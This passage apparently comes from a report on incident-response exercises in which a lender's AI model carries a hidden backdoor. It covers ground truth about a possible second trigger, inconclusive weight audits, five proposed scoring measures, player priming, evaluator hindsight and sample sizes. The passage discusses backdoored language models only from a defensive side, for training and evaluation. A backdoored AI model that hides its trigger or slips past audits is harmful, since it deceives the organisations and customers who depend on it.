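The ground truth must specify whether the second trigger exists, because someone may ask for an audit of the weights. The audit can be inconclusive, as GPT-6 Astra's audits were for 99% of clean models in experiments by Zeng and colleagues. Evaluators should then judge the players' decision by what they knew. If the evidence is identical with and without a second trigger, a team that suspends the model shouldn't score higher just because the designer included one.

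### How exercises assess players now

Large exercises rely mostly on what people saw and remembered. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) had over 2,200 participants from more than 200 organisations, and drew its findings from observations, questionnaires and debriefs. Its eight findings cover topics such as incident reporting and information sharing, and none gives the share of players who spotted the attack.

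The French exercise had 200 professionals from 70 companies, with 50 facilitators and observers. ANSSI published recommendations but no scores. Some of the recommendations are useful to a scenario designer, such as watching for drift in false-alarm rates, keeping a manual fallback and limiting automatic decisions in critical settings. But a summary of discussions can't show how many people held each view. The summary on crisis management begins with the need for a significant overhaul of existing strategies and ends with the statement that no complete rethink is necessary. The discussion groups may have disagreed, or they may have changed their minds.

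Smaller exercises have used more exact methods. Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education*, studied 81 participants in 24 teams across two 90-minute cyber exercises. The exercises had 17 and 18 milestones, such as blocking a malicious website. Teams got two points for each important milestone they reached and one for each secondary milestone. Two instructors also scored the teams' written messages, and the researchers had language models score the same messages by the same rules. GPT-4o often disagreed with the instructors, while GPT-5.2 came considerably closer to their scores.

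Milestones would work well for some parts of a backdoor exercise, such as asking the provider when it collected the training data, but they are less good at showing whether a team understood what had happened. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) describes another approach, in which observers record timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness as the team moves from observing to acting. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes further measures for exercises on manipulation campaigns, including the time to a first hypothesis, the explanations players reject and the number of premature attributions. These measures would transfer easily to a backdoor scenario.

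The closest precedent for scoring players against a hidden history is *Enhanced Training for Cyber Situational Awareness in Red versus Blue Team Exercises* (Carbajal, Stevens-Adams and colleagues, 2012), a study at Sandia National Laboratories. Thirteen people in three teams investigated an attack by several connected adversaries, and each team then had 30 minutes to draw what had happened. The true story had five plotlines that met at 13 points. The team that had learned its tools through accounts of attackers' methods drew five plotlines and found seven of the meeting points. The other two teams drew four and three plotlines and found none of the meeting points.

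All three teams had uncovered a similar number of clues, so the drawings captured a difference that a count of clues would have missed. The study can't show that the training caused the difference, because three teams are too few and members of the best one had attended an average of three hacking contests, compared with 1.25 in each of the others.

### Five measures for a hidden past

None of these exercises has published results for the following measures, so they are proposals. The examples use the lender's timeline.

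| Measure | What evaluators record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the onset question | Minutes from the first activation in play until someone asks when the compromise began | 100 minutes if play starts at 9:00 and the question comes at 10:40 |
| Dating error | Days between the players' estimate and the ground truth | 108 days if they date the break-in to the lender's first use of the model |
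| Inspectable share | Days with surviving inputs and answers, divided by the exposure window | 90 of 195 days, or 46% |
| Unsupported all-clears | Messages that treat "no activation seen" as "not affected" | "No customers were affected over the summer" |
| Fallback date | Whether the replacement version predates the compromise | January training passes, late March fails |

To measure dating error, evaluators need to ask a precise question. "When did it start?" could mean the break-in on 1 February, the poisoning on 10 March, the release on 2 May or the lender's first use on 20 May, and a team could get one of these right while evaluators mark it against another. It also helps to ask players for a range that they are 80% sure contains the date. If eight teams each give ranges for three dates, about 19 of the 24 ranges should contain the true date, and far fewer would suggest overconfidence.

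The lender's records determine its inspectable share, 46%, and the players have to work that out. Evaluators can record whether they do, and whether they then look elsewhere for the missing 105 days. Many customers in CISA's 2024 exercise were surprised by how little their cloud providers could see of what customers ran on the service. Some players will similarly assume that the AI provider has copies of everything, and they could be just as wrong.

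A team could avoid unsupported all-clears by saying nothing, so controllers should require a statement to the regulator by a fixed time, such as 15:00. In a good statement, the lender might say that it has found two earlier activations, that its logs go back only to 2 September and that it can't rule out others before then.

For the fallback measure, a model that the provider trained in mid-February predates the poisoning but not the break-in, so its safety depends on the provider's assurance that the attackers hadn't yet changed anything. Players who ask about those five weeks deserve credit whichever version they choose. Returning to manual work also passes if the 17 people needed to do it exist.

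### Primed players and obvious clues

Players who know that an exercise is about AI will suspect the model sooner than they would at work. Designers can't avoid this entirely, because they have to invite the right specialists. But they can describe the theme more broadly, for instance as a supplier problem that disrupts lending, and include suppliers other than the AI provider. The French exercise used a television bulletin about the office assistant to prime its players in another direction, although they already knew from its title to expect AI.

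Priming affects some of the five measures more than others. It probably shortens the time to the onset question a good deal, so that time is a poor guide to how players would perform in ordinary work. It helps much less with working out dates or choosing a clean version. At Sandia, Carbajal and colleagues told all three teams at the outset that the challenges contained a hidden story, but two still failed to connect its parts.

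Hindsight is a problem for the debrief. ANSSI's standard debriefing slides show players the concealed phases of the attack in grey, beside the visible ones in black. This explains the scenario clearly, but it also makes the October ticket about a missing default look like an obvious warning. Controllers can reduce the effect by having players write down, at 10:00, noon and 15:00, what they think has happened, how sure they are and what they would check next. The debrief can then compare the grey phases with what players believed at the time. It should also show the October ticket among the other tickets players received that morning.

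Evaluators have the same problem throughout the exercise, since they know the plot from the start. One way around this is to add a second evaluator who sees only what the players have seen. If the second evaluator finds a decision reasonable and the informed evaluator calls it a blunder, the informed evaluator may be marking the players down for not knowing the plot.

### What a single run can measure

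One run isn't enough to estimate how often organisations would detect a backdoor. A team could succeed in a single run even if only 5% of teams would spot it. If seven out of ten teams spot it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is still about 35% to 93%. To estimate a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, a designer would need about 96 independent teams.

More participants don't necessarily mean more independent trials. In the 2022 Cyber Storm, organisations learned from news about one another, which was good for the response but meant that one detection could cause several others. Adding milestones doesn't solve the problem either. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, analysed 23 teams over five sessions and found substantial differences between teams, with an intraclass correlation of 0.20.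 This figure, ρ, expresses how similar one team's results are to each other. With m milestones, a team provides roughly as much information about teams in general as this number of independent results:

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{18}{1 + 17 \times 0.20} \approx 4$$

The calculation is approximate because the researchers estimated the correlation on a logarithmic scale, but 18 ticks on one team's score sheet clearly provide far less evidence than 18 teams would.

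Some results, however, need only one run because they don't depend on who is playing. The inspectable share depends on the lender's retention policy, so it would be 46% in every run. The fallback doesn't depend on the players either. If the oldest version the provider can still supply dates from late March, the lender can ask the provider the next morning to keep older ones.
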